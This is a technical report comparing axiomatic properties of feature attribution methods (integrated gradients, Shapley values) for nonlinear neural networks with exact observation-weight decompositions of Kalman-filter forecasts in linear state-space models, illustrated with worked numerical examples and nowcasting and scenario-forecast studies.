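# Axiomatic guarantees of feature attribution: nonlinear neural networks compared with linear state-space forecasting

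## Attributions, baselines and the properties asked of them

Feature attribution techniques explain a single prediction of a statistical or machine-learning model. An attribution gives each input a signed score for how much it contributed to the prediction. For a model that rates loan applications, the attribution for one applicant might contain a large positive score for income and a smaller negative one for existing debt. Developers use these scores to debug models, and a doctor who sees which part of a scan led to a diagnosis can better judge whether to trust it.

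A linear state-space model forecasts a time series by tracking a hidden state through linear equations. Each forecast is a weighted sum of past observations, plus a term for the starting state, so the terms of the sum are natural attribution scores. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of nonlinear functions that mix them, so its output rarely separates into one term per input. Researchers have proposed dozens of attribution methods for networks, and the methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

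Experiments do not easily show which attribution method is right. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, found that no empirical test they could think of distinguished a faulty attribution method from a faulty model or from the side effects of unnatural inputs. They instead used axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution ought to have and that a method can be proved to satisfy or violate.

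The axiomatic approach comes from cooperative game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley derived a player's expected pay-off in a cooperative game from three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the approach to games with a continuum of players, and economists turned it into a rule for dividing the cost of a project among its participants, where the cost is a function of their demands. Attribution is the same problem with inputs in place of participants and the model's output in place of the cost. Several explanation methods already used Shapley's formula by 2017, when Sundararajan, Taly and Yan adapted the Aumann–Shapley rule to neural networks as integrated gradients. The same year, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting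 Model Predictions*, built a general framework called SHAP on the 1953 value.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes a gap in the analogy between cost sharing and feature attribution. A cost function is zero when there is no demand and never falls as demand rises, so no participant receives a negative share. A network's output, however, can rise or fall from its value at the baseline, so attribution scores must be able to be positive or negative.

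### Model, input and baseline

Let f be a model that takes n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number. A classifier with many outputs counts as many such functions, one for each class. The baseline x′ = (x′₁, …, x′ₙ) is a second input of the same kind, which serves as the point of comparison. An attribution method is a rule A that turns the input, the baseline and the model into a vector of n scores:

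A(x, x′, f) = (A₁, …, Aₙ)

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, use essentially this definition and point out that it is broad. Even a rule that returns zero for every input of every model satisfies it, so further properties are needed to tie the scores to the prediction.

Attributions use a baseline because credit and blame are comparative. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that anyone who blames an outcome on a cause has in mind what would have happened without that cause. They suggest representing absence with a completely black image for an image model and a vector of zeros for a text model. Other common choices are the average input and a distribution of baselines, usually the training data. With a distribution, the average prediction over the baselines replaces f(x′).

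Feature attributions usually depend on a baseline, even when the people computing them think they have none. For a linear model, the obvious score for an input is its coefficient times its value. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, point out that this score compares the input with zero, which can be an arbitrary choice. Their example is a linear model with height, weight and gender as inputs. If the data code men as 0, a man's gender receives a score of 0. If the data code men as 1, and the coefficients change so that every prediction stays the same, the same man's gender receives −10. Using the average input as the baseline gives the same score under both codings, but the average gender is half male and half female, a value that no person in the data has.

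Many methods give a score of zero to any input that equals its baseline value. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, which Lundstrom and colleagues call a problem when the picture shows a blackbird. Sarpong and Commey give a smaller example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), both inputs have changed, and integrated gradients and the Shapley value both assign one half to each input. From the baseline (1, 0), only x₂ has changed, and integrated gradients assigns it the whole difference of 1. Neither result is an error, because the two use different baselines.

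### Two small forecasters

Two forecasters with two inputs are enough to show most of what follows. Suppose that a and b are two observations of a series, and that a forecaster predicts the next value from them. The linear forecaster is

L(a, b) = 0.6a + 0.3b,

and the nonlinear one has an extra term:

N(a, b) = 0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1·a²·b.

The input is a = 2, b = 1 and the baseline is (0, 0), where both forecasts are zero. The linear forecast is 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, and the formula directly gives the split into 1.2 for a and 0.3 for b. The nonlinear forecast is 1.9. The additional 0.4 comes from an interaction, a part of the output that no sum of functions of single inputs can reproduce. The interaction term is zero whenever either input is zero, so neither observation produces the 0.4 alone, and it remains open how much of it to attribute to each.

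### The six properties

Sundararajan and colleagues propose six properties, and Lundstrom and colleagues restate them as formulas. Below, z is any input to the model, and x is the particular input being explained.

- Completeness: A₁(x, x′, f) + … + Aₙ(x, x′, f) = f(x) − f(x′). The scores sum to the prediction minus the prediction at the baseline.
- Linearity of the method: A(x, x′, αf + βg) = α·A(x, x′, f) + β·A(x, x′, g), for any models f and g and any numbers α and β. The attribution of a weighted sum of models is the same weighted sum of their attributions.
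- Dummy: if f(z) stays the same however zᵢ alone changes, for every z, then Aᵢ(x, x′, f) = 0. An input that the function does not depend on scores zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping zᵢ and zⱼ never changes f(z), and if xᵢ = xⱼ and x′ᵢ = x′ⱼ, then Aᵢ(x, x′, f) = Aⱼ(x, x′, f). Two inputs with the same role and the same values receive the same score.
- Single-change sensitivity: if xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ, if xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every other j, and if f(x) ≠ f(x′), then Aᵢ(x, x′, f) ≠ 0. When only one input has moved and the prediction has moved with it, that input does not score zero.
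- Implementation invariance: if f(z) = g(z) for every z, then A(x, x′, f) = A(x, x′, g). Two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions.

The names of these properties vary between papers. Completeness is called "efficiency" in game theory, "local accuracy" by Lundberg and Lee, and "summation-to-delta" in the literature on DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through a network. Sundararajan and colleagues call single-change sensitivity "Sensitivity(a)" and the dummy property "Sensitivity(b)", although the first requires a nonzero attribution and the second requires an attribution of zero.

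Completeness puts the scores in the same unit as the model's output. As Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain, the size of a score is then the amount by which the input moved the output, and its sign shows the direction. This matters most where people use the output as a number, as they do with a forecast or with the insurance premium estimates that Sundararajan and colleagues mention. It matters less to a user who only wants the top label of an image classifier.

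*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) justifies linearity on the grounds that an attribution already forces a model into the form of a sum, so it should at least preserve any sums the model contains. For example, when a forecast is the average of several models' forecasts, linearity makes its attribution equal to the average of their separate attributions.

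Implementation invariance requires a method to give the same attributions to any two networks that compute the same function. A program can compute the interaction term of N as 0.1 times a² times b, or as 0.1 times a times the product ab, with the same result for every a and b. A method that passes scores backward through each step of the calculation could give the two programs different attributions. Networks often have more parameters than they need, so two training runs can produce the same function with different parameters. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for that reason.

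All six conditions refer to f, the function the model computes. Shapley-based methods also construct a value function, which gives an output when only some inputs are present. Sundararajan and Najmi show that a method can satisfy the dummy property for the value function and still give a large score to an input the model never uses. A claim that a method "satisfies dummy" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the function.

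Completeness implies single-change sensitivity only if inputs that have not changed score zero. Single-change sensitivity requires that if only one input differs from the baseline, the whole difference in output goes to that input. Sundararajan and colleagues stated the implication without the extra condition, and Sarpong and Commey repeated it in 2026, although Lundstrom and colleagues had already pointed out that the condition was needed. If the nonlinear forecaster's baseline is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), only a changes, and the forecast rises from 0.3 to 1.9. Scores of 0 for a and 1.6 for b are complete because they sum to the right total, but they give nothing to the only input that changed. Integrated gradients avoids this because its formula multiplies each score by the input's distance from the baseline, which is zero for an unchanged input.

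### Three meanings of "additive"

The word "additive" turns up all over this literature with three meanings.

Lundberg and Lee define an "additive feature attribution method" as one whose explanation is a small model that sums the scores, g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ, where zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is its score. This is the "Additive" in SHAP. Chen and colleagues likewise call attributions additive when they sum to a specific value, such as the prediction.

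In game theory, additivity means that the value of the sum of two games is the sum of their values. For models, this is linearity of the method without the weights α and β. Sources use these terms inconsistently too. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics calls the plain sum rule "linearity", and *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes local accuracy as "known as additivity in game theory", which confuses a statement about the scores for one model with a statement about two models.

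Statisticians call a model additive if it has no interactions, so that f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Additivity in this sense is a property of the model alone. The linear forecaster L is additive, and so is a model with the terms a² and √b, but N is not. An attribution method can still assign scores to N's inputs that add up to exactly 1.9. This report uses the terms completeness, linearity of the method and additive model to distinguish the three ideas.

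The term "linearity" can mislead because it also has a weaker definition. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls a method linear if, whenever the model is additive, each input's score equals the score it would get from its own function fᵢ alone. Full linearity, together with completeness and the dummy property, implies this condition, but the converse fails. The weaker condition does not constrain the scores for N, which is not additive, so it does not guarantee even the 1.2 and 0.3 from N's linear terms. The weaker definition is an advantage for a negative result, because the result then covers more methods.

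### What the properties settle, and what they do not

Three of the properties determine the linear forecaster's attributions uniquely. L is the sum of two models, 0.6a and 0.3b. The first does not depend on b, so b scores zero by the dummy property and a receives all of 1.2 by completeness. In the second, a scores zero and b receives 0.3 for the same reasons. By linearity, the attributions for L are the sums of these, 1.2 for a and 0.3 for b. The same steps work for any additive model, where input i receives fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(x′ᵢ) even if fᵢ is nonlinear, so the split can be ambiguous only when inputs interact.

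For the nonlinear forecaster, linearity again separates out the 1.2 and the 0.3, and completeness fixes the sum of the two remaining scores at 0.4. The other properties do not determine how to split that 0.4. The dummy property does not apply because the interaction term depends on both observations, and symmetry does not apply because a²b changes when a and b are swapped. Single-change sensitivity does not apply because both observations differ from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use another function, the smaller of two numbers, to show that integrated gradients and the Shapley value can give different splits even though both have all six properties. They call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". Both methods have uniqueness theorems, but each theorem adds a further condition or restricts which methods are considered.

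Attribution scores are faithful if they agree with what the model does when its inputs change (the literature has several definitions, which are not equivalent). The six properties do not guarantee this, so the scores may be unfaithful whichever of these methods is used to divide the 0.4. For example, suppose a model has one input and computes f(a) = a² − 2a, with input a = 2 and baseline 0. The output is zero at both points, so every complete method must give the input a score of zero. Yet if a rises from 2 to 3, the output rises from 0 to 3.

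Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials whose authors took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. They warn that, in general, a zero score does not show that the model ignores small changes in an input, and a positive score does not show that raising the input raises the output. Linear models are an exception. In L, the score of 1.2 for a distance of 2 from the baseline is 0.6 per unit, which is exactly how much one more unit of a adds to the forecast from any starting point.

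## Exact decomposition of a forecast in a linear state-space model

The coefficients of the small forecaster L appear in its formula. A linear state-space model has the same kind of coefficients, but they do not appear in its equations because the observations affect the forecast through a hidden state that the model re-estimates every period. Substituting one equation into another reveals them.

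### The model and the Kalman filter

A linear state-space model consists of two equations:

sₜ₊₁ = F·sₜ + uₜ₊₁

yₜ = H·sₜ + vₜ

The state equation moves the hidden state s from one period to the next and adds a random shock u with variance Q. The observation equation links the data y to the state and adds measurement noise v with variance R. F and H are fixed matrices, or single numbers if there is one state and one series. In a model of the economy, the state might be the underlying growth rate, and the data might be monthly statistics that each measure it with some error.

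The Kalman filter is a procedure for estimating the state as the data arrive. Let ŝₜ be the estimate of sₜ from all observations before period t, and let Pₜ be the variance of its error. In the version that QuantEcon's *The Kalman Filter and Vector Autoregressions* derives, the arrival of yₜ sets off four calculations:

- the surprise, eₜ = yₜ − H·ŝₜ
- the gain, Kₜ = F·Pₜ·Hᵀ·(H·Pₜ·Hᵀ + R)⁻¹
- the new estimate, ŝₜ₊₁ = F·ŝₜ + Kₜ·eₜ
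- its error variance, Pₜ₊₁ = F·Pₜ·Fᵀ + Q − Kₜ·H·Pₜ·Fᵀ

The gain determines how far a surprise moves the estimate. It is large when the current estimate is uncertain and small when the data are noisy. The formulas for the gain and the variance do not contain the data, so a forecaster who knows F, H, Q, R and the starting variance could compute every gain before seeing any observations. This is why the forecast is linear. If the gain depended on the data, the third formula would multiply one function of the data by another.

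### Observation weights

Putting the formula for the surprise into the formula for the new estimate gives

ŝₜ₊₁ = (F − Kₜ·H)·ŝₜ + Kₜ·yₜ.

The estimate ŝₜ has the same form one period earlier, so it can be replaced in turn:

ŝₜ₊₁ = Kₜ·yₜ + (F − Kₜ·H)·Kₜ₋₁·yₜ₋₁ + (F − Kₜ·H)·(F − Kₜ₋₁·H)·ŝₜ₋₁

Repeating the step back to the first period leaves only observations and the starting estimate ŝ₁. Multiplying by H then turns the estimate of the next state into a forecast of the next observation:

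forecast of yₜ₊₁ = w₁·y₁ + w₂·y₂ + … + wₜ·yₜ + B₀·ŝ₁

The coefficient wⱼ is the observation weight of yⱼ, and B₀ is the weight of the starting estimate.

Koopman and Harvey (2003), in *Computing Observation Weights for Signal Extraction and Filtering*, gave algorithms that compute these weights for any linear state-space model without multiplying out a separate chain of matrices for each observation. Caspi and Ginker (2026), in *What Drives the Scenario?*, restate the recursion for estimates of the state. For a forecast of the next observation, it starts from Bₜ = H and repeats two steps for j = t, t − 1, …, 1:

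wⱼ = Bⱼ·Kⱼ

Bⱼ₋₁ = Bⱼ·F − wⱼ·H

Bⱼ is the effect of the estimate ŝⱼ₊₁ on the final forecast. The first step follows because an observation affects that estimate through the gain. The second step passes the effect back one period. It includes a subtraction because a higher estimate in period j also makes the observation yⱼ less of a surprise. After the last round, the remaining B₀ is the weight of the starting estimate.

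A related recursion gives the weights for the Kalman smoother, which estimates the state at a past date from both earlier and later observations. The R package *wex*, available on CRAN, computes both filter and smoother weights, and its documentation includes a numerical check on the Nile data, a standard test series. For the fiftieth observation, the filter estimates a level of 849.307 and the smoother 834.9828, and the weighted sums of the observations match both estimates to the last printed digit.

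### A worked example

The local level model is the simplest case. F and H are both 1, so the state is a level that drifts at random, and each observation is that level plus noise. Suppose the gain is 0.5 in every period. This happens when the shocks to the level have half the variance of the measurement noise and the filter starts at its long-run error variance. The starting estimate is 0 and the observations are 2, 4 and 6. Running the filter forwards gives estimates of 1, 2.5 and 4.25, and the last is the forecast. Running the recursion backwards gives the weights.

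| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| First observation | 2 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Second observation | 4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Third observation | 6 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Forecast | | | 4.25 |

The four weights sum to 1 because this is a local level model, but the weights in other linear state-space models need not. QuantEcon gives an example in which the state shrinks towards zero by a tenth each period. The gain settles at about 0.312, and each observation's weight is 0.588 times that of the next more recent one, so the latest three observations have weights of 0.312, 0.183 and 0.108. An infinite series of these weights sums to only about 0.76, because the model always forecasts some return towards zero.

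The starting estimate contributes nothing in the table only because its value is 0. With a starting estimate of 8, the forecast would be 5.25, and the additional 1 would not come from any observation. Software usually makes the starting estimate's contribution negligible. Ginker's package manual, *Exact Observation Weights for the Kalman Filter and Smoother*, gives a default starting estimate of zero with a very large variance, such as a million. With the Nile example's noise variance of about 15,000, the first observation alone reduces the starting estimate's weight to 1.5%.

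### Revisions and news

Now a fourth observation arrives, with a value of 8. The forecast was 4.25, so the forecast error is 3.75. Multiplying this error by the gain of 0.5 gives a revision of 1.875, which raises the forecast to 6.125.

Recomputing the contributions gives 0.125, 0.5, 1.5 and 4. The new observation contributes 4, far more than the revision, because the contributions of the three older observations have halved and now sum to 2.125 less than before. If the new observation had been 4.25, the forecast would not have moved, yet the new observation would have contributed 2.125 and the older ones would have lost the same amount. The surprise times the gain, which equals the revision, therefore explains why a forecast moved much better than changes in contributions do.

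Economists use this idea in nowcasting, the estimation of current conditions from early data. Statistical offices publish GDP weeks after the end of the quarter, while surveys, production figures and prices come out continually in the meantime, often several on the same day. Bańbura and Modugno (2010), in *Maximum likelihood estimation of factor models on data sets with arbitrary pattern*, derived the link between such releases and the revision of a forecast. Bańbura, Giannone and colleagues (2013), in *Now-casting and the real-time data flow*, write it as

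new forecast − old forecast = δ₁·(y₁ − expected y₁) + … + δⱼ·(yⱼ − expected yⱼ),

where y₁ to yⱼ are the newly published figures and the expected values are the model's forecasts of them from the older data. Each difference is the "news" in one figure. The weights δ take account of how the surprises relate to GDP and to each other, so two releases that carry the same information share the credit for it. With a single new figure, the formula reduces to the ordinary Kalman update. An analyst can use it to report, for example, that the GDP forecast rose because industrial production was higher than expected, and by how much.

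Bańbura and colleagues prefer news to changes in contributions for explaining forecast revisions, because a series' contribution can change without any new data on that series. Computing news requires a model that forecasts its own inputs, which rules out a regression of GDP on a few indicators or a neural network that outputs only GDP. The formula also assumes that the parameters are known and that a new release adds figures without revising old ones, although statistical offices often revise them.

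In 2003 the Federal Reserve Board began a project to nowcast GDP with a model of this type, and by 2013 the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund also had versions. Research at central banks still builds on observation weights, as in the 2026 paper that Caspi and Ginker published at the Bank of Israel.

Surprises can decompose the whole forecast as well as a revision. In the local level example, the first three surprises are 2, 3 and 3.5. Half of each gives 1, 1.5 and 1.75, which again sum to 4.25, so both decompositions are exact, but the first observation now receives 1 instead of 0.25. With weights, an observation's score is how much the forecast would fall if that observation were zero and the others stayed the same. With surprises, the score is how much the observation revised the forecast when it arrived, so a later observation's score reflects only the part of its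 value that the filter had not already forecast.

### Why attribution methods agree on a linear model

Once the parameters and the set of available observations are fixed, the forecast is a function of the form

f(x) = c + w₁·x₁ + … + wₙ·xₙ,

where the inputs x are the observations and c collects the starting term and any constants. Three common attribution methods return the same scores for such a function.

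Gradient times distance multiplies the output's partial derivative with respect to each input by that input's distance from the baseline. The derivative with respect to xᵢ is wᵢ everywhere, so the score for xᵢ is wᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Integrated gradients multiplies xᵢ − x′ᵢ by the average of the partial derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input. In a linear model this derivative is wᵢ everywhere, so the score is again wᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

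The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the output when that input moves from its baseline value to its actual value, taken over every order in which the inputs could change. In a linear model, replacing x′ᵢ with xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) regardless of which other inputs have already changed, so the Shapley value is also wᵢ·(xᵢ − x′ᵢ).

Any method that has completeness, linearity and the dummy property also gives these scores, by the same argument that determined the scores of L. The scores sum to the forecast minus the baseline forecast because the constant c cancels.

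The contributions in the table use a baseline of zero. If the baseline is instead 2 in all three periods, the baseline forecast is 1.75 and the scores are 0, 0.5 and 2. Forecasters often set the baseline when they prepare the data. For example, *A look into the factor model black box* (Bańbura and Rünstler, 2006) rescales every monthly series to a mean of zero before it enters the model of euro area GDP. Each contribution in the results is therefore relative to the historical average of the series.

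### A scenario with 40 imposed values

Caspi and Ginker apply the same formula to scenario forecasts, in which a forecaster imposes future paths on some variables and a model fills in the rest. Central banks routinely publish such scenarios to show, for instance, what tighter credit would do to inflation. Caspi and Ginker ask which of the imposed values matter.

The model is a vector autoregression (VAR), which predicts each variable from recent values of all the variables. It uses five quarterly US series from 1986 to 2015: GDP growth, core inflation, the federal funds rate, the oil price, and the credit spread, which is the gap between corporate and government bond yields. It is called a VAR(2) because each prediction uses data from the previous two quarters. A VAR is a linear state-space model whose state is the recent data, so the Kalman smoother can treat imposed future values as observations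 and estimate the missing ones.

In the scenario, the credit spread widens by about two percentage points and then partly recovers, while the oil price climbs to about 60% above its baseline and falls back. Two paths over 20 quarters make 40 imposed values. The revision to the inflation forecast s quarters ahead is

revision(s) = Σⱼ Σₗ wⱼ(s, l)·(scenario valueⱼₗ − baseline valueⱼₗ),

where j is the variable, l is the quarter of the imposed value, and wⱼ(s, l) is the observation weight. The baseline is the model's own forecast without the scenario. Imposing exactly those values would leave the inflation forecast unchanged, so the terms account for the entire revision.

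A value assumed for a later quarter can have weight in the forecast for an earlier one. For example, an assumed credit spread in the eighth quarter can change the inflation forecast for the fifth, because a wide spread later makes it more likely that conditions were already worsening. The weights also depend on which other values the scenario fixes. If the forecaster imposes one variable in the first quarter only, its weights equal a generalized impulse response, a standard measure of how a typical shock to one variable affects the others. Caspi and Ginker show that the two are no longer equal when the scenario fixes a path over several quarters.

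They rank the 40 values by the sum of each value's absolute contributions over all 20 forecast horizons. The top ten are all credit spreads from 2016 to 2018, and oil's contributions are about ten times smaller. When they keep those ten values and reset the other 30 to the baseline, the smaller scenario explains about 94% of the variation in the inflation revision. Because the model is linear, the revision in the smaller scenario is the sum of the ten terms it keeps. The 94% therefore measures how concentrated the scenario is and does not independently test the attribution.

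### Importance shares and signed contributions

Caspi and Ginker also report how important each variable is to the forecast. They multiply every weight by the standard deviation σ of its variable, drop the sign, and divide by the total:

importance of j = Σₖ |wⱼₖ·σⱼ| / Σᵢ Σₖ |wᵢₖ·σᵢ|

Here k runs over all periods, past and imposed. A second measure, marginal importance, counts only the imposed periods in the numerator. It ranges from roughly 24% to 32% across horizons. These percentages are shares of the total standardized weight. Caspi and Ginker describe them as shares of the total forecast, but the forecast does not appear in the formula.

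A model that forecasts 0.5a − 0.5b shows the difference between importance shares and contributions. If a and b vary equally, each has an importance of 50%. When both are 4, their contributions from a baseline of zero are +2 and −2, and the forecast is 0. Because importance shares are always positive, they cannot cancel, and they do not sum to the forecast or to a revision. But a forecaster can compute them before choosing any numbers for the scenario, since they depend only on the weights and past variability.

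A variable can have low importance and still contribute noticeably to a forecast. According to the documentation of *cforecast*, the CRAN package used for this example, the model's inflation forecast is not very sensitive to oil, but oil contributes visibly to it, mainly because the scenario moves the oil price so far.

The sign of a contribution depends on both the sign of the weight and whether the input is above or below its baseline. An input that is 2 below its baseline and has a weight of −0.5 contributes +1. So even in a linear model, a positive contribution alone does not imply that raising the input would raise the forecast.

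Negative weights are common in practice. In one model in the *wex* documentation, ten Israeli indicators measure a single hidden factor, whose month-to-month coefficient is −0.37. All ten indicators have a positive weight in the latest month and, because that coefficient is negative, a negative weight in the month before. A weak reading in that earlier month therefore raises the current estimate. Summed over the months, the contributions include 0.065 from trade revenue, 0.060 from employment and −0.023 from service revenue, within a total of 0.188.

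Mistaking the units of an input can similarly lead to misreading its contribution. Caspi and Ginker's paper lists the oil price in dollars per barrel, but the published code uses quarterly percentage changes as the model's input. In the fifth quarter of the coded scenario, oil falls from 75 to 72 dollars, so the input is −4%, even though the price is still far above the first quarter's 48 dollars. The contribution is therefore the effect of the 4% fall, not of the high oil price.

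### Substituting a value and deleting it

The scores describe what happens when an input takes its baseline value, but not what happens when it is missing, because a missing observation changes the weights of the other observations.

Suppose a state has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and two signals each equal the state plus noise with variance 1. The signals are 3 and 0. The prior and the two signals are equally precise, so each gets a weight of 1/3. The estimate of the state, which is also the forecast of a further signal, is 1. With a baseline of zero, the contributions are 1 for the first signal and 0 for the second.

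Deleting the second signal leaves only the prior and the first signal, each with a weight of 1/2, and raises the forecast by 0.5 to 1.5. The second signal was therefore lowering the forecast even though its contribution was zero. That contribution is still correct as a measure of what happens when the baseline value replaces the signal's value, because both are 0 and the forecast does not change. Shapley values that represent an absent input by deleting it would give different scores, even for this linear filter.

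Deleting a signal is equivalent to replacing it with a baseline that depends on the other data. Given only the first signal, the model's forecast of the second is 1.5. Replacing the second signal with 1.5 instead of 0, while keeping both weights at 1/3, gives (3 + 1.5)/3 = 1.5, the same as deleting it. The same distinction applies to Caspi and Ginker's smaller scenario, which sets 30 values back to the original baseline. Treating those values as missing would instead make their estimates depend on the ten that remain, and the weights would be different.

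News also depends on the pattern of data, through the order in which the data are published. If the signal of 3 arrives first, it raises the forecast by 1.5, and the signal of 0 then lowers it by 0.5. If the signal of 0 arrives first, it leaves the forecast unchanged, and the signal of 3 then raises it by 1. If both arrive together, the signal of 3 contributes 1 and the signal of 0 contributes 0. The contributions sum to 1 in all three cases.

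This matters in practice because some series are published later than others. Bańbura and Rünstler forecast euro area GDP from 76 monthly series: 32 on real activity such as industrial production, 22 from surveys and 22 from financial markets. Surveys come out at the end of the month they describe, but industrial production follows six to eight weeks later. To see the effect of these delays, they compared data with the actual pattern of missing values to an artificial data set in which every series was available at once. The figures below show each group's average absolute contribution as a percentage of the average absolute forecast, for forecasts made in the last month of the quarter being forecast.

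| Group | With actual delays | Without delays |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | 61% | 35% |
| Financial data | 37% | 29% |
| Real activity | 25% | 52% |

Each column sums to more than 100% because contributions with opposite signs partly cancel in the forecast but not in the absolute averages. The largest contributions come from surveys under the actual delays and from real activity without delays. Bańbura and Rünstler note that the weights depend only on the parameters and on which observations are missing, not on the observed values.

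They also deleted whole groups of series and measured the increase in filter uncertainty, the part of the forecast's standard error that comes from not knowing the state. Without publication delays, deleting the surveys raised it only from 0.021 to 0.023, even though the surveys' contributions averaged 35% of the forecast. Data with a large contribution can therefore be removed with little increase in uncertainty, here because real activity data contain similar information and their weights adjust after the deletion. With the actual delays, deleting the surveys raised filter uncertainty from 0.037 to 0.068.

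### Fixed parameters and linear extensions

The decomposition treats the parameters as given, but forecasters estimate them from the same data that they attribute the forecast to. Suppose a forecaster assumes that each value is ρ times the previous one. The only observations are 4 and then 2, so the estimate of ρ is 2/4 = 0.5 and the next forecast is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With ρ fixed, the latest observation has a weight of 0.5, so changing it from 2 to 3 would raise the forecast to 1.5. If the forecaster also re-estimates ρ, it becomes 3/4 = 0.75 and the forecast becomes 0.75 × 3 = 2.25. The forecast is linear in the data only while the parameters stay fixed. Bańbura and Rünstler held them fixed when they deleted groups of series, because they wanted to examine the model as it stood.

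The decomposition remains exact when F, H and the noise variances change over time, provided that the changes do not depend on the observations. It also remains exact when observations are missing, because the filter gives them a weight of zero and recomputes the other weights. The same is true when the noise is not normally distributed, although the Kalman filter is then only the best linear estimator and a nonlinear one might do better.

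In a regime-switching model, the economy moves between hidden regimes with different parameters. The forecast is not linear in the data, because the forecaster also uses the data to infer the current regime. Suppose the gain is 0.2 in a calm regime and 0.8 in a turbulent one. A surprise of 1 might leave a 90% probability of calm, for an average gain of 0.26 and a revision of 0.26. A surprise of 4 might reduce that probability to 50%, for an average gain of 0.5 and a revision of 2, so a surprise four times as large produces a revision almost eight times as large.

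The extended Kalman filter handles nonlinear models by using linear approximations around the current state estimate. If the observation is the square of the state plus noise, the filter uses H = 2ŝₜ. The estimate ŝₜ depends on earlier observations, so the gain does too. A forecaster can still hold the gains at their computed values and calculate a weight for each observation. But a different observation would have produced different gains, so multiplying the weight by the change in that observation no longer gives the exact change in the forecast. Neural networks that place nonlinear functions between state-space layers lose the exact decomposition for the same reason.

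## Shapley values applied to a neural network

In a neural network, unlike a linear model, the effect of changing one input usually depends on which other inputs have already changed. For the nonlinear forecaster N, changing a from 0 to 2 adds 1.2 to the forecast when b is 0 and 1.6 when b is 1. The Shapley value averages these effects.

### The formula and its uniqueness

A cooperative game consists of n players and a rule v that gives a value to every group of them, with zero for the empty group. Suppose the players arrive one at a time, and each receives the amount by which the group's value rises on their arrival. The Shapley value of player i is the average of this amount over all n! orders of arrival:

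φᵢ = (1/n!) · Σ [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

The sum runs over the orders, and Pᵢ is the group that arrives before i. Many orders put the same group in front of i, so an equivalent formula sums over groups:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S ranges over every group that excludes i, and |S| is its size. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

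If the six properties are restated for players instead of inputs, this rule satisfies four of them: completeness, linearity, the dummy property and symmetry. It is complete because the payments in any one order sum to the value of the full group. The other three properties follow directly from the formula.

No other rule has all four properties. The proof starts with unanimity games, in which a group has the value 1 if it contains every member of a chosen set T, and 0 otherwise. Players outside T make no difference, so the dummy property gives them zero. The members of T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares, and completeness makes each share 1/|T|. Every game is a weighted sum of unanimity games. The weight of T is its Harsanyi dividend, the value that T produces beyond the dividends of the smaller groups inside it:

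d(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |L|) · v(L), summed over all groups L within T

Linearity then leaves only one possible score for player i, the sum of d(T)/|T| over all groups T that contain i.

The proof needs symmetry, although Lundberg and Lee claimed that their other conditions made it redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample in which the model is x₁x₂x₃, every input is 1, and the reference values are almost always 0. A rule that always credits the inputs in the order x₁, x₂, x₃ meets the other conditions but gives almost all the credit to x₃.

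### Turning a network into a game

Chen and colleagues point out that machine-learning models are not cooperative games. A network needs a number for every input, so it has no output for "a without b". Before anyone can apply Shapley's formula, they must choose a value function, which supplies an output for every subset of the inputs. The uniqueness theorem guarantees the four properties for the value function v. Whether they also hold for the network f depends on how v represents f. Three choices are common:

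- Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). Absent inputs take their baseline values.
- Background average: v(S) = E[f(x_S, Z_rest)]. Absent inputs take the values of an example Z drawn at random, usually from the training data, and v is the average output.
- Conditioning: v(S) = E[f(Z) | Z_S = x_S]. The average covers only examples that share the values of the present inputs.

Papers also call the background average "marginal" or "interventional", and conditioning "observational". In each case, v(∅) is the reference prediction, and subtracting it from every v(S) gives the empty group a value of zero.

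With a fixed baseline of (0, 0), the value function of *N* is 0 with neither observation, 1.2 with *a* alone, 0.3 with *b* alone and 1.9 with both. If *a* is added first, *a* receives 1.2 and *b* receives 0.7. If *b* is added first, *b* receives 0.3 and *a* receives 1.6. The Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, 1.4 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*. The dividends are 1.2 for *a*, 0.3 for *b* and 0.4 for the interaction between them, which the formula splits equally.

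The split would be equal whatever the form of the interaction, because the value function contains only the outputs at four points. Doubling a quadruples the term 0.1·a²·b, while doubling b only doubles it, but replacing the term with 0.2·a·b would leave all four outputs, and hence both scores, unchanged.

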